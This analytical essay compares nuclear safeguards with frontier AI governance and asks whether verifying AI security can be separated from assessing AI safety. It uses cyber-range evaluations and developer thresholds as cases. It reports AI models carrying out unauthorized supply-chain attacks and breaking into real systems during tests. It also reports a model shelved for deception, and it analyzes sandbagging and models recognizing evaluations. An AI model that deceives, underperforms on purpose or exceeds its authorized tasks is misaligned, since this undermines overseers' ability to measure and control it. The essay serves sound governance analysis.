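# Can security verification be separated from safety assessment in frontier AI?

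## How nuclear governance separates diversion from accidents

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, need two kinds of outside check. In security verification, an outside party checks that nobody has stolen or diverted AI models, weights or chips, or used them for development that an agreement forbids. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer. Safety assessment means judging whether an AI system could cause serious harm, including unintended harm, and whether the developer's protections, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits, are adequate.

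Governments that want both security verification and safety assessment have to decide whether one body can do both or each needs its own. The best-known example of dividing them is nuclear energy. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose statute took effect in 1957, check that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, while national regulators try to prevent accidents. Inspectors and regulators may visit the same reactor and read some of the same logbooks, but they answer different questions and report to different authorities. Separability is the degree to which the people performing each function can reach and act on their conclusions without the other's evidence and without exposing the other's sensitive information. The nuclear functions are less separable than organization charts suggest, but they are still fairly separable, mainly because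 the inspectors ask such a narrow question.

### Safeguards, safety and security

Nuclear safeguards are the measures by which the IAEA checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. They guard against diversion, which means moving a permitted item or activity to a forbidden use or holder. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and must conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. These agreements cover all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities and exist "for the exclusive purpose of verification" of its promises (IAEA, 2022). Parties may not supply nuclear material or specialized equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards, so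 a country that wants to import reactor fuel also has a practical reason to admit inspectors.

Nuclear safety means protecting people and the environment against radiation risks. Nuclear security means preventing, detecting and responding to criminal or other deliberate unauthorized acts, chiefly theft of material and sabotage of plants. National regulators adopt these IAEA definitions in the SMR Regulators' Forum's *Safety, Security and Safeguards from a Regulatory Perspective* (2023), which compares the three fields for small modular reactors. National governments, rather than the IAEA, are mainly responsible for both safety and security.

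Safeguards differ from safety mainly because, as the SMR Regulators' Forum notes, the adversary in safeguards is the operator and the state. A government cannot reassure its neighbors by certifying itself, so outsiders have to inspect. Safety involves no adversary. A country whose reactor melts down is usually the first to suffer, and other countries can trust its motives even where they doubt its competence.

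Fallout crosses borders, and nuclear safety has treaties too. The Convention on Nuclear Safety had 87 parties in September 2019, according to World Nuclear News' *INSAG highlights links between safety and security* (2019). The convention is binding, but it relies on peer review, in which each party reports on its own plants and the others review the report. Cornel Feruta, then the IAEA's acting head, described the work around such treaties as an exchange of views among the parties on best practices. The IAEA also writes safety standards for countries to adopt and offers reviews of operating plants. It can require access to check for diversion, but it can mostly only advise on accidents.

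| | Safeguards | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | A state moving material to weapons | Equipment failure and human error | Theft and sabotage by outsiders or insiders |
| Who judges | The IAEA and some regional bodies | National regulator | National authority |
| International element | Binding agreements with inspections | Conventions, shared standards, peer review | Conventions and guidance |
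| Usual handling of information | Confidential reports to the inspectorate | Open where possible | Restricted to few people |

### How inspectors reach a finding

The IAEA's work on a plant starts with design information from the state. This covers the plant's layout and containment features, the form and quantity of the nuclear material, the route the material takes, and the procedures for accounting for it. The IAEA uses this information to define material balance areas, which are zones for which it can establish everything that enters and leaves, and to choose where to measure.

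The operator keeps two sets of records. Accounting records list the amount and location of each material and every change to either. Operating records describe how the plant ran. For a reactor, they include the heat it produced over the period and the position of each fuel element. A running reactor consumes uranium and creates plutonium, so inspectors use the heat figure to calculate how much of each the fuel should now contain.

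During a visit, the inspectors compare the two sets of records with each other and with the state's reports, calculate how much nuclear material should be there, and then count and measure what is there. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes three streams of information that analysts in Vienna check against each other: what the state reports, what the IAEA collects itself, and what comes from outside sources such as news reports, scientific papers and other states. Krawec attributes the system's reliability to this redundancy.

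The most favorable result a country can get is the IAEA's "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the state remains in peaceful activities. To draw it, the agency must have found no sign of missing declared material, undeclared production at declared plants, or undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. The annual findings for the five nuclear-weapon states, which voluntarily offer some of their civilian plants for inspection, are narrower but similarly worded. *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, in Nuclear Engineering International, reports that material in the selected facilities "remained in peaceful activities" or left safeguards as the agreements allow. None of these findings concerns cooling pumps, operator training or evacuation plans. Whether a reactor passes depends on whether all its fuel is in place, regardless of how well it is run.

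IAEA inspectors judge quantities and declarations, and do not need to form a view about motives, let alone hazards. The IAEA glossary defines diversion under a comprehensive agreement to include removing material "for purposes unknown", so inspectors do not have to show that anyone was building a bomb. It is enough that material has left peaceful use and nobody can account for it. The glossary also excludes a country's intentions from the agency's analysis of the technically plausible routes by which the country could obtain material for a weapon.

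### The material balance and its limits

The core calculation is simple bookkeeping:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant begins the period with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 45 kg. Its books should show 105 kg. If staff measure only 104 kg in stock, 1 kg is unaccounted for.

The meaning of that kilogram depends on the plant. Fuel at a power reactor comes in separate assemblies that an inspector can count, so the expected difference is zero and any gap needs investigation, even if it turns out to be a clerical error. At a plant that dissolves, mixes or presses material in bulk, the IAEA expects a non-zero figure, because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error and bulk processing adds to it. Sometimes the figure is negative, which means the plant appears to have gained plutonium.

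The IAEA compares such figures with the significant quantity, the approximate amount of material at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), 25 kg of uranium-235. One missing kilogram of plutonium is an eighth of a significant quantity. The same loss in eight successive periods would add up to a full significant quantity, so inspectors also total the differences over time. They distinguish abrupt diversion, where someone takes the material all at once, from protracted diversion, where someone takes it in small amounts that might each pass for measurement error.

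These thresholds are conventions, influenced partly by cost. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore estimates that if the IAEA adopted 4 kg, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and member states would have to pay for the extra inspections. Moore worries that a country might divert enough for a weapon while staying under the official threshold. How quickly inspectors need to notice a loss also depends on the material. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready could turn plutonium metal into weapon components in 7 to 10 days, plutonium in spent fuel in one to three months, and low-enriched uranium in three to twelve months.

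The method works poorly at large plants. When a plant closes its material balance, the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of 0.2% for uranium enrichment, 0.5% for making plutonium fuel, and 1% for reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from spent fuel. For a reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, 1% is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The 80 kg is a standard deviation, so a plant that had lost no material would still show a discrepancy larger than that in about one year out of three. Suppose inspectors accept a false alarm in one year out of twenty and want a 95% chance of detecting a real loss. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the loss has to reach about 3.3 standard deviations, or roughly 260 kg, which is more than thirty significant quantities. To detect a loss of 8 kg with the same confidence, they would need an uncertainty of about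 0.03%. If they close the books monthly, each balance covers only about 670 kg. Provided the 1% uncertainty still holds, the loss they can reliably detect in a single month then falls to about 22 kg, which is still nearly three significant quantities.

Inspectors therefore combine material accounting with physical checks. The SMR Regulators' Forum calls accounting fundamental and lists containment, surveillance and monitoring as its complements. Walls force material through known exits, and seals and cameras show whether anyone used another way out. The IAEA acknowledges that it cannot provide absolute assurance, but its finding is useful because everyone can see how it was calculated and roughly how large an undetected error could be.

 

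### Where the fields overlap

Safety regulators and safeguards inspectors use much of the same evidence. A facility's layout, its containment and the record of its reactor's power matter to both. Accidents also appear in safeguards records, because operators must record how they investigated the cause and size of any accidental or unmeasured loss of nuclear material. The IAEA's accounting codes use one category, "other loss", for both accidental loss and theft. Reactor physics can also matter to both regulators and inspectors. The SMR Regulators' Forum warns that a core with surplus reactivity, meaning more capacity to sustain the chain reaction than it needs, might let an operator irradiate hidden uranium without affecting the readings that inspectors monitor.

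Overlaps like these motivated the "3S" movement, which has pressed since the early 2000s for treating safety, security and safeguards together. Its best argument is that designers used to finish a reactor around its safety requirements and add security and safeguards later, and the retrofits cost money and sometimes made things worse. *Interfaces among Safety, Security, and Safeguards (3S)* (Liu, Sanders and Pope, 2015) traces both the conflicts and the synergies to access, and the forum's examples support this. Barriers that slow a thief also slow staff escaping a fire. Radiation can keep inspectors out of a room they need to see. An IAEA equipment cabinet could topple in an earthquake and damage a safety system.

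Security analysts use safety engineers' accident models to identify the equipment that most needs guarding. Nobody can estimate how often terrorists will attack a given plant, so analysts set the probability of an attack at one and use the models to calculate the chance that it would damage the core.

The forum, however, mostly wants to integrate design work and communication. Its members agreed on 28 common positions, one of which holds that changing the assessment principles of the three fields would be neither realistic nor necessary. They also maintain that surveillance systems for domestic security do not serve IAEA safeguards, and that designers should make room for both without interference. Duplicate cameras are useful because an inspector who relied on the operator's cameras would be relying on the party under inspection. Still, the forum accepts joint use of some operator equipment.

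France has gone furthest in defending separation. *The French Touch of the 3S Concept* (Vial, 2021), written by the deputy head of the country's safeguards authority, describes separate authorities for safety, security and safeguards, each with its own rules. The safety authority carried out more than 1,800 inspections a year, including visits to hospitals and laboratories, and the security department carried out about 150. The IAEA and the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) made 334 safeguards inspections in 2019, and France added none of its own.

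Vial found good reasons to connect safety with security, and security with safeguards, but saw no need to connect safety with safeguards. Vial's formula for this was "3S = 2 x 2S". In France, one technical institute kept a central account of all civil nuclear material, which the security department used to guard against theft and the safeguards authority used to prepare declarations to the IAEA. Operators already sent design information to the international inspectors in a set format, and adding safeguards questions to the safety license would have burdened an already heavy application. Keeping the two separate meant, in effect, that operators described the same building twice.

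This is the view of one official from a nuclear-weapon state that accepts safeguards voluntarily, and Vial grants that links between all three fields can seem natural in a country with a single nuclear authority. Still, it identifies the clearest division in the system, which is between diversion and accidents, with security sharing something with each.

Safety and security also differ in how they handle information. Safety improves when operators publish their failures and learn from one another's, while security depends on keeping certain facts from attackers. *Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2019), by WENRA, an association of European nuclear regulators, gives examples of such facts, including the number of guards, their response times and the attack scenarios they prepare for. Yet WENRA also wants operators to record and evaluate every event in both fields, because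 a safety failure may reveal a security weakness and vice versa. In an emergency, it advises treating events as "cause agnostic" until someone confirms what started them, because responders cannot wait to learn whether a stuck valve, for example, is the result of wear or sabotage. Even when there is no emergency, French law requires safety inspectors to tell the security department about findings that may interest it.

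### What changes with AI

Much writing on AI governance already borrows from this history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do so and sorts them into four groups: the early years of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. The last two groups follow the nuclear division between diversion and accidents. Writers on institutions look to the IAEA, often to propose or reject an international AI agency, and focus on verification. Writers on domestic regulation look to nuclear power and aviation regulators, and focus on risk thresholds, liability and incident reports.

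Critics of the analogy rightly object that software is intangible, AI changes fast, private companies lead its development, and governments do not agree about its risks as they did about nuclear risks after Hiroshima. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even if AI and nuclear technology are not very similar, because understanding why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also informative.

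Material accounting suits chips better than model weights. Inspectors can count chips, as they count fuel assemblies. Krawec proposes a confidential hardware inventory modeled on the lists that nuclear plants submit, but rates it hard to achieve without a central body to require it. Material accounting would not detect a thief copying weights, because the original stays in place and the closing stock still matches the records.

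Computation falls somewhere between the two. It is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations by a computer, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. A compute record, which shows which chips ran, where, for how long and on what kind of work, could support something like a balance. But while the significant quantity for plutonium is fixed at eight kilograms, Kamel (2024) argues in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* that a significant quantity of computation would always keep changing, because better algorithms achieve more with the same amount.

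An IAEA inspector does not have to test plutonium to learn that it can be used in a bomb, because that is long-established physics and is recorded in the agency's tables. An AI model's capabilities, however, have to be discovered, usually through a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether the model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into networks or helping to make a biological weapon. Safety assessors need the result to judge the risk, and security verifiers may need the same result to know which models an agreement covers and how closely to guard them.

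Safety assessors also use alignment tests, which examine how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives or exceeds its authorized task, rather than what it can do. One outcome they fear is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' authority in a way they cannot promptly stop or reverse. Nuclear material poses no equivalent risk because it cannot take actions of its own.

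"Security" has two meanings in AI, and computer scientists usually use it to mean protecting a system from attackers. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines safety as preventing harm that a system might do to the outside world, and security as protecting the system from malicious outsiders. It cites the nuclear field as a precedent for keeping the two apart, and shows that their methods differ. Safety engineers can often work with probabilities, but security engineers have to assume the worst, because an attacker who finds a fault that occurs by accident once in a million uses may be able to trigger it every time.

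Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish safety, which concerns unintended harm, from security, which concerns deliberate attack. They use the example of a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, will reveal random corruption, but an attacker who alters the message can compute a new checksum. Preventing this requires a code that depends on a secret key.

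Neither pair of definitions fully separates safety from security. Lin and colleagues describe how a failure of one can lead to a failure of the other. A hijacked car can crash, and a model with a predictable bias gives propagandists something to exploit. Separating the two by intent is also difficult because whoever has to respond first often does not know the intent, a problem that the European nuclear regulators' advice on emergencies anticipates.

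The other meaning of security, and the one used in security verification, is protecting one or more nations from what rivals and criminals might do with AI. A company with excellent defenses against hackers could secretly train a model that a treaty forbids. It would fail security verification despite being secure by the computer scientist's definition. Protection from attackers still matters because stolen weights could reach a forbidden holder. Safety assessment is broader than safety in Lin and colleagues' sense because it includes the help a model might give to people who mean harm.

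Under these definitions, the division in AI does not exactly match the nuclear one. Security verification combines the IAEA's job of catching states or operators that break their promises with one part of domestic nuclear security, keeping thieves out. Those two fields shared an account in France. Safety assessment includes deliberate misuse, which nuclear regulators would hand to their security colleagues. The clean French separation of safety from safeguards is therefore unlikely to apply to AI without some adaptation.

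### Three tests of separability

Three questions make it possible to compare cases.

1. Own evidence: can each function reach its conclusion from evidence that it gathers or checks for itself, without relying on the other's findings?
2. Independent action: can each function act on its conclusion without the other's agreement?
3. Contained information: does what each function learns stay with the people who need it for that function?

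Nuclear governance largely keeps the evidence on diversion separate from the evidence on accidents. Inspectors and safety regulators both need the plant's layout and power history, but inspectors verify the nuclear material themselves and never need the regulator's opinion of the reactor. Sharing raw records does little harm here, but sharing a judgment would do more because an error in it would affect both conclusions.

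The nuclear case for separation is even stronger when it comes to enforcement, because safeguards and safety authorities can act independently. The IAEA's Board of Governors can respond when a state breaks its safeguards agreement, regardless of whether its reactors are safe. A national regulator can fine an operator or withhold a license without a finding from the IAEA. Physical access is the exception. Safety rules may keep an inspector out of a radioactive area, and the plant then has to provide another way to check.

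Contained information is the hardest of the three, because inspectors inevitably see more than they need, and AI inspections could leak information in this way. Technical remedies include information barriers and secure enclaves. An information barrier, an idea familiar from research on warhead inspection, is a device or procedure that examines secret evidence and releases only an agreed answer. A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that runs agreed code on data that neither the machine's owner nor outsiders are meant to read.

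Other remedies need no equipment. Safety and security staff work out together which parts of a plant a saboteur would attack, but the official description of the expected attackers is often secret. The SMR Regulators' Forum describes using a generic attacker for this work, so that safety engineers can contribute their knowledge of the plant without seeing the secret description.

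## Model evaluations that serve both functions

A dangerous-capability evaluation can show a security verifier how closely to guard a model and a safety assessor how much harm the model could do. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without human help. A verifier and an assessor would both want that result, but they would look for different things in most of the steps that led to it.

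### From a threat to a score

Evaluators first choose a threat. For Zero Energy, one of its simulated computer networks, or cyber ranges, AISI chose a complete attack on a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. An earlier range, The Last Ones, simulated a small, weakly defended network in which AISI had deliberately left a route for models to find. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete that range. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* notes that AISI could not tell from this result whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

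Zero Energy was meant to help answer that question. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, and left no deliberate way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

A security verifier would want a short, stable list of threats, because the parties to an agreement must know in advance which models the agreement covers. A safety assessor would want to add a threat whenever a new kind of harm became plausible, including harms no government had thought to put in a treaty. Zero Energy would suit both, but they might disagree about what to build next.

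The next step is access to the model. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, without the cyber protections that OpenAI applies in public use. These conditions are right for judging the consequences of theft, because a thief who copies the weights is not subject to the developer's filters and account monitoring, and can retrain the model to refuse less.

A safety assessor also needs results from testing the model without its protections, but has to know how well the protections work too. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra with cyber requests designed to get around its refusals. The model refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. This improvement matters a great deal for public release, but hardly at all if someone steals a copy of the model.

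Evaluators also have to know that they are testing the right model. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list this as one of three main difficulties when countries evaluate each other's models. The others are making the tests effective and keeping the process secure for both sides, for which they suggest secure enclaves.

The two functions need evaluations of different versions of a model. The safety assessor wants to test the version that people will use. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter protections than the version AISI tested, so AISI's result does not describe the public product. The security verifier wants to test the most capable version on the developer's computers, whether or not the developer plans to release it.

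AISI could test these models because OpenAI gave it access. Rost (2026) points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that developers can withdraw this access at any time, and that AISI cannot compel disclosure, require changes or block a release. Safety assessors can do useful work by invitation because a developer often wants to know what is wrong with its model. Security verification by invitation would be much weaker, since a party breaking an agreement could stop inviting the verifiers.

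Evaluators then try to draw out the model's full ability, a process called elicitation, by giving it tools, time and a budget and trying different instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but Thesis9 reports that AISI cautioned it might have succeeded with more time, more text to work with or different prompting. A security verifier has to consider what a well-funded government could do with stolen weights, perhaps after months of further training. A safety assessor has to consider that case and many others in which the attacker has fewer resources, such as a single criminal with a few hundred dollars.

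Scoring Zero Energy was comparatively easy, because a model either compromised the network or did not.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate despite the small sample. If its true success rate on this range were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time.

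Failures are harder to interpret. A model that succeeds in breaking in on one attempt in ten would still fail twelve times in a row about 28% of the time, and an attacker who can afford $168 per attempt can probably afford more than twelve attempts.

AISI acknowledged several weaknesses in the test. It accidentally gave the models too much access to internal systems at the start, so they began roughly where an attacker with a foothold but no login credentials would be. The network had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders. It was also smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users. In its next version, AISI plans to test starting outside the network separately from starting with a foothold.

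The setup error would matter to both a security verifier and a safety assessor, because a head start could push a model over a threshold it would otherwise miss. The absence of defenders matters more to the safety assessor, who must estimate how much damage the model would do to real companies. Still, AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do.

### Comparing the score with a threshold

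Developers mostly set their own thresholds. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also requires protections during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

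OpenAI counts a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- without human intervention, it can find previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them; or
- it can devise and carry out new strategies for complete cyberattacks on hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal".

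In August 2026, before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model was Critical. GPT-6 Astra then became OpenAI's first model with that rating. OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating on November 17, four days after AISI finished testing it. AISI's published results support the rating, mainly under the second condition.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security testing company Irregular, reports less dramatic results from another outside test. The model averaged 100% success on individual tasks in both simulated network attacks and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On tasks that required evading detection, it succeeded 52% of the time, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular judged that the model could pose meaningful risk to real systems, but did not see it succeed against fully hardened targets.

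AISI and Irregular can both be right because they tested the model on different targets. But OpenAI's rating depends on the word "hardened", which has no agreed measure, so two competent cyber evaluators might disagree about whether the same model is Critical. By contrast, inspectors with good scales will agree on whether a container holds the IAEA's eight kilograms of plutonium, even if that figure is a debatable convention. The vagueness of "hardened" leaves room for judgment in a company's own policy, but under a treaty, any party could use it to dispute an unfavorable rating.

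A Critical rating triggers both stronger protection of the weights and tighter limits on use. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) lists stricter isolation, encryption of checkpoints and monitoring among OpenAI's responses. Checkpoints are saved copies of the weights, so encrypting them mainly protects against theft. Monitoring can catch misuse as well as misbehavior by the model. Isolation serves both functions because barriers against theft can also contain the model.

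Anthropic and Google DeepMind have linked security and deployment protections in similar ways, though not for every capability. Anthropic's May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* paired a security standard for model weights with a deployment standard. Anthropic applied both to Claude Opus 4 that month because it could not rule out that the model had reached the policy's threshold for help with weapons. Google DeepMind's September 2025 revision of its *Frontier Safety Framework* set "critical capability levels" and handled security and deployment separately for each.

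| Developer and capability | Effect on weights | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Critical cyber ability | Stricter isolation, encrypted checkpoints | More refusals, monitoring, vetted access |
| Anthropic (2025): significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Higher security standard | Higher deployment standard |
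| Anthropic (2025): fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company | Higher security standard | A written case that the company has dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals |
| Google DeepMind (2025): enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to add severe expected harm | Higher recommended security | Protections and a review before release |
| Google DeepMind (2025): substantially faster AI development | Higher recommended security than for cyber | A review that also covers large-scale internal use |

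The thresholds for automating AI research differ from the others because a model that could do AI research would be very valuable to a thief, while an ordinary customer might do little harm with it. For these thresholds, the 2025 policies therefore put more weight on security, and on the risk of the model itself misbehaving inside the company, than on filtering customers' requests.

These policies change often. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause development, and critics cited this in a November statement organized by the Center for AI Safety. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considers its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously. OpenAI also has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for models covered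 by the European Union's AI Act. It relies on specific legal thresholds for training computation, which the *Preparedness Framework* does not, and the two may define catastrophic risk differently. One model can therefore be subject to two sets of definitions.

Some thresholds do not depend on a test score. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models. A security verifier could not confirm such a finding by testing a model. It would have to examine the company's research plans and forecasts, which are among the secrets a rival would most like to see.

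When a threshold does depend on a score, two bodies could easily divide the response. One could check that the developer had encrypted its checkpoints, and the other that the model refused dangerous requests. Neither would need the other's permission, so this arrangement would pass the test of independent action. It would do less well on the test of own evidence if both bodies relied on a single judgment of whether the model had crossed the threshold. If that judgment wrongly put the model below the threshold, the developer might guard the weights too lightly and release the model too freely, and neither body would catch the other's mistake.

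### One result, many decisions

The Zero Energy result bears on at least eight decisions, by several different organizations:

- whether OpenAI's Critical rating is correct;
- what OpenAI must do while it is still developing a model, before anyone outside can use it;
- how readily the public version should refuse cyber requests, and which approved security users should get the more permissive version;
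- how strongly to isolate the weights and who may handle copies;
- how companies and public bodies should defend their own networks;
- what AISI should test next, and how far it should revise its forecasts;
- whether a future international agreement should cover the model, and how quickly its inspectors would need to detect a theft; and
- how long guarding the weights would keep the capability away from others.

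The first three decisions belong mainly to safety assessment, and the fourth and the last two mainly to security verification. The fifth, national cyber defense, belongs to neither. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) treats progress in frontier models as a change in every organization's risk. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that NCSC urged organizations to revisit their risk assessments. To give that advice, NCSC needed to know what the models could do, but not why they did it or how well OpenAI guarded them.

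The last decision requires comparing the score with those of open-weight models, which anyone can download. AISI found in 2025 that these models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months in its cyber evaluations, and it later measured a narrower gap. It cautioned that open-weight models might not match more recent jumps in ability as quickly. Unlike plutonium, a model's capabilities can become freely available through later open-weight releases. If that will happen in six months, preventing theft delays access by six months, which may still be very valuable to people patching their software.

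Eight decisions can use the same measurement and still be made separately. A security body could receive the score, the test conditions and the model's identity, while a safety body could receive the same information plus the evidence about protections. Evidence about how the model behaves makes this separation difficult.

### What alignment tests add

Reuters reported that OpenAI had canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, September 28, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

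OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November even though it rated the model's cyber capability Critical, its highest level, but a poor alignment result stopped the release of another model. This makes sense if OpenAI believes it can limit what outsiders do with a capable model but is less confident in limits on a model that does not comply with them. OpenAI also requires an alignment evaluation before its own staff use a model, and a bad result can block that use.

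The reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra would be of little use to someone guarding its weights. But canceling the release does not delete the weights, which may still be valuable to a thief, and an agreement that restricts capable models should presumably cover unreleased ones. A security verifier would need to know that the model existed, how capable it was and where the copies were, but would not need the examples of deception.

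In practice, though, evaluators often find evidence of both kinds in the same place. A record of a cyber test shows whether the model got in, and also whether it stayed within its instructions on the way. AISI published an incident report in 2026 about unsanctioned behavior by an AI agent during a routine cyber evaluation. In a separate set of simulations, it found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. (In a supply-chain attack, an intruder reaches a target by tampering with software or services that the target relies on.)

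Testers outside AISI have had more serious trouble. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that in the summer of 2026, models from four developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got into real systems during security tests. Most used simple methods, such as logging in with exposed credentials. AISI, by contrast, kept Zero Energy disconnected from the internet. Even a body that cared only about capability would therefore need to understand how models misbehave, at least to keep its tests from causing harm.

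### Why a low score depends on the model's effort

A capable model might fail a test because the evaluators gave it poor tools, because it was unlucky, or because it deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Better tools and more runs help with the first two problems but may not help with sandbagging.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *t* be the probability that a capable model tries, and *m* the probability that it fails even though it tries. Its chance of a low score is then:

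P(low score | capable) = (1 − t) + t × m

Suppose an inspector initially puts the probability that a model can break into a network at 50%. Suppose also that a model without the ability always scores low, and that a capable model that tries still scores low 5% of the time (*m* = 5%). If the inspector is certain that a capable model would try, a low score reduces the probability that the model is capable to about 5%. If the inspector is only 80% sure, the probability falls to about 19%.

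Better cyber tests would hardly lower the probability. Even if the inspector reduced *m* to zero, so that every capable model that tried would succeed, it would still be about 17%. The rest of the doubt comes from *t*, which cyber tests alone do not measure. The inspector would also need evidence about the model's behavior, which alignment testers study.

High scores do not have this weakness, because a model cannot break into a network by pretending it can, although evaluators still have to rule out leaked answers and setup errors. Evaluators therefore usually need no alignment evidence to conclude that a model is dangerous enough to guard. They do need it to conclude that a model is harmless enough to leave unguarded, and an inspectorate would be asked to reach that second conclusion about many models.

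There is good evidence that models can often recognize tests. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell evaluations from ordinary use. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a simple human baseline reached 0.92. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), written by a panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Rost cites research in which models detected tests with up to 80% accuracy, and argues that even full access to weights and training logs would not resolve the problem.

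There is less evidence that models deliberately underperform on tests than that they recognize them, and most of it comes from artificial situations that gave the model a reason to underperform. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and the evaluator Apollo Research described such behavior in controlled tests, but they had no evidence that deployed models were about to start scheming in seriously harmful ways. An inspector today might reasonably assume that most models try on most capability tests, but should still check that assumption, because a model that hid its abilities well would look just like one that lacked them.

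A government or company might also want its model to score low. A developer could submit a weaker version, or train the model to do badly on the inspectors' tests. Security verification exists to catch this kind of deception by the inspected party. Whether the model showed its full ability would then matter for security as well as safety, and the verifier would want some alignment expertise of its own.

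Nuclear inspectors have to deal with dishonest operators too. They seal containers and bring their own instruments because an operator might falsify records or swap a sample. But once they have the right sample, the plutonium emits the same radiation regardless of who measures it or what the consequences of the result will be.

### Could a specialist security body do the testing?

Governments could still reasonably give capability tests to a specialist security body, which could report a score without assessing deception or obedience. AISI already publishes separate reports on these subjects. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) addresses whether the models can find and exploit a way into a defended network, while AISI's report on supply-chain attacks covers what GPT-6 Astra does without permission. A government that needs only the capability results could receive them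 without the findings on unauthorized behavior.

Cyber and biology tests are also well suited to specialists. The people who know most about attacking networks often work in or around intelligence agencies, and people who write test questions about biological weapons have good reasons to keep those questions secret. Some US benchmarks are already classified. General safety assessors do not need to see such questions as long as they can trust the score.

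Rost gives the main argument against this arrangement, which is that verifying a model's capabilities requires ability comparable to the model's own. Nuclear inspectors need no such ability to count centrifuges and measure isotopes. Tests can show that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. Rost concludes that unless proposals for an "IAEA for AI" solve this problem, they will copy the agency's institutional form without the physical measurements that make its findings credible.

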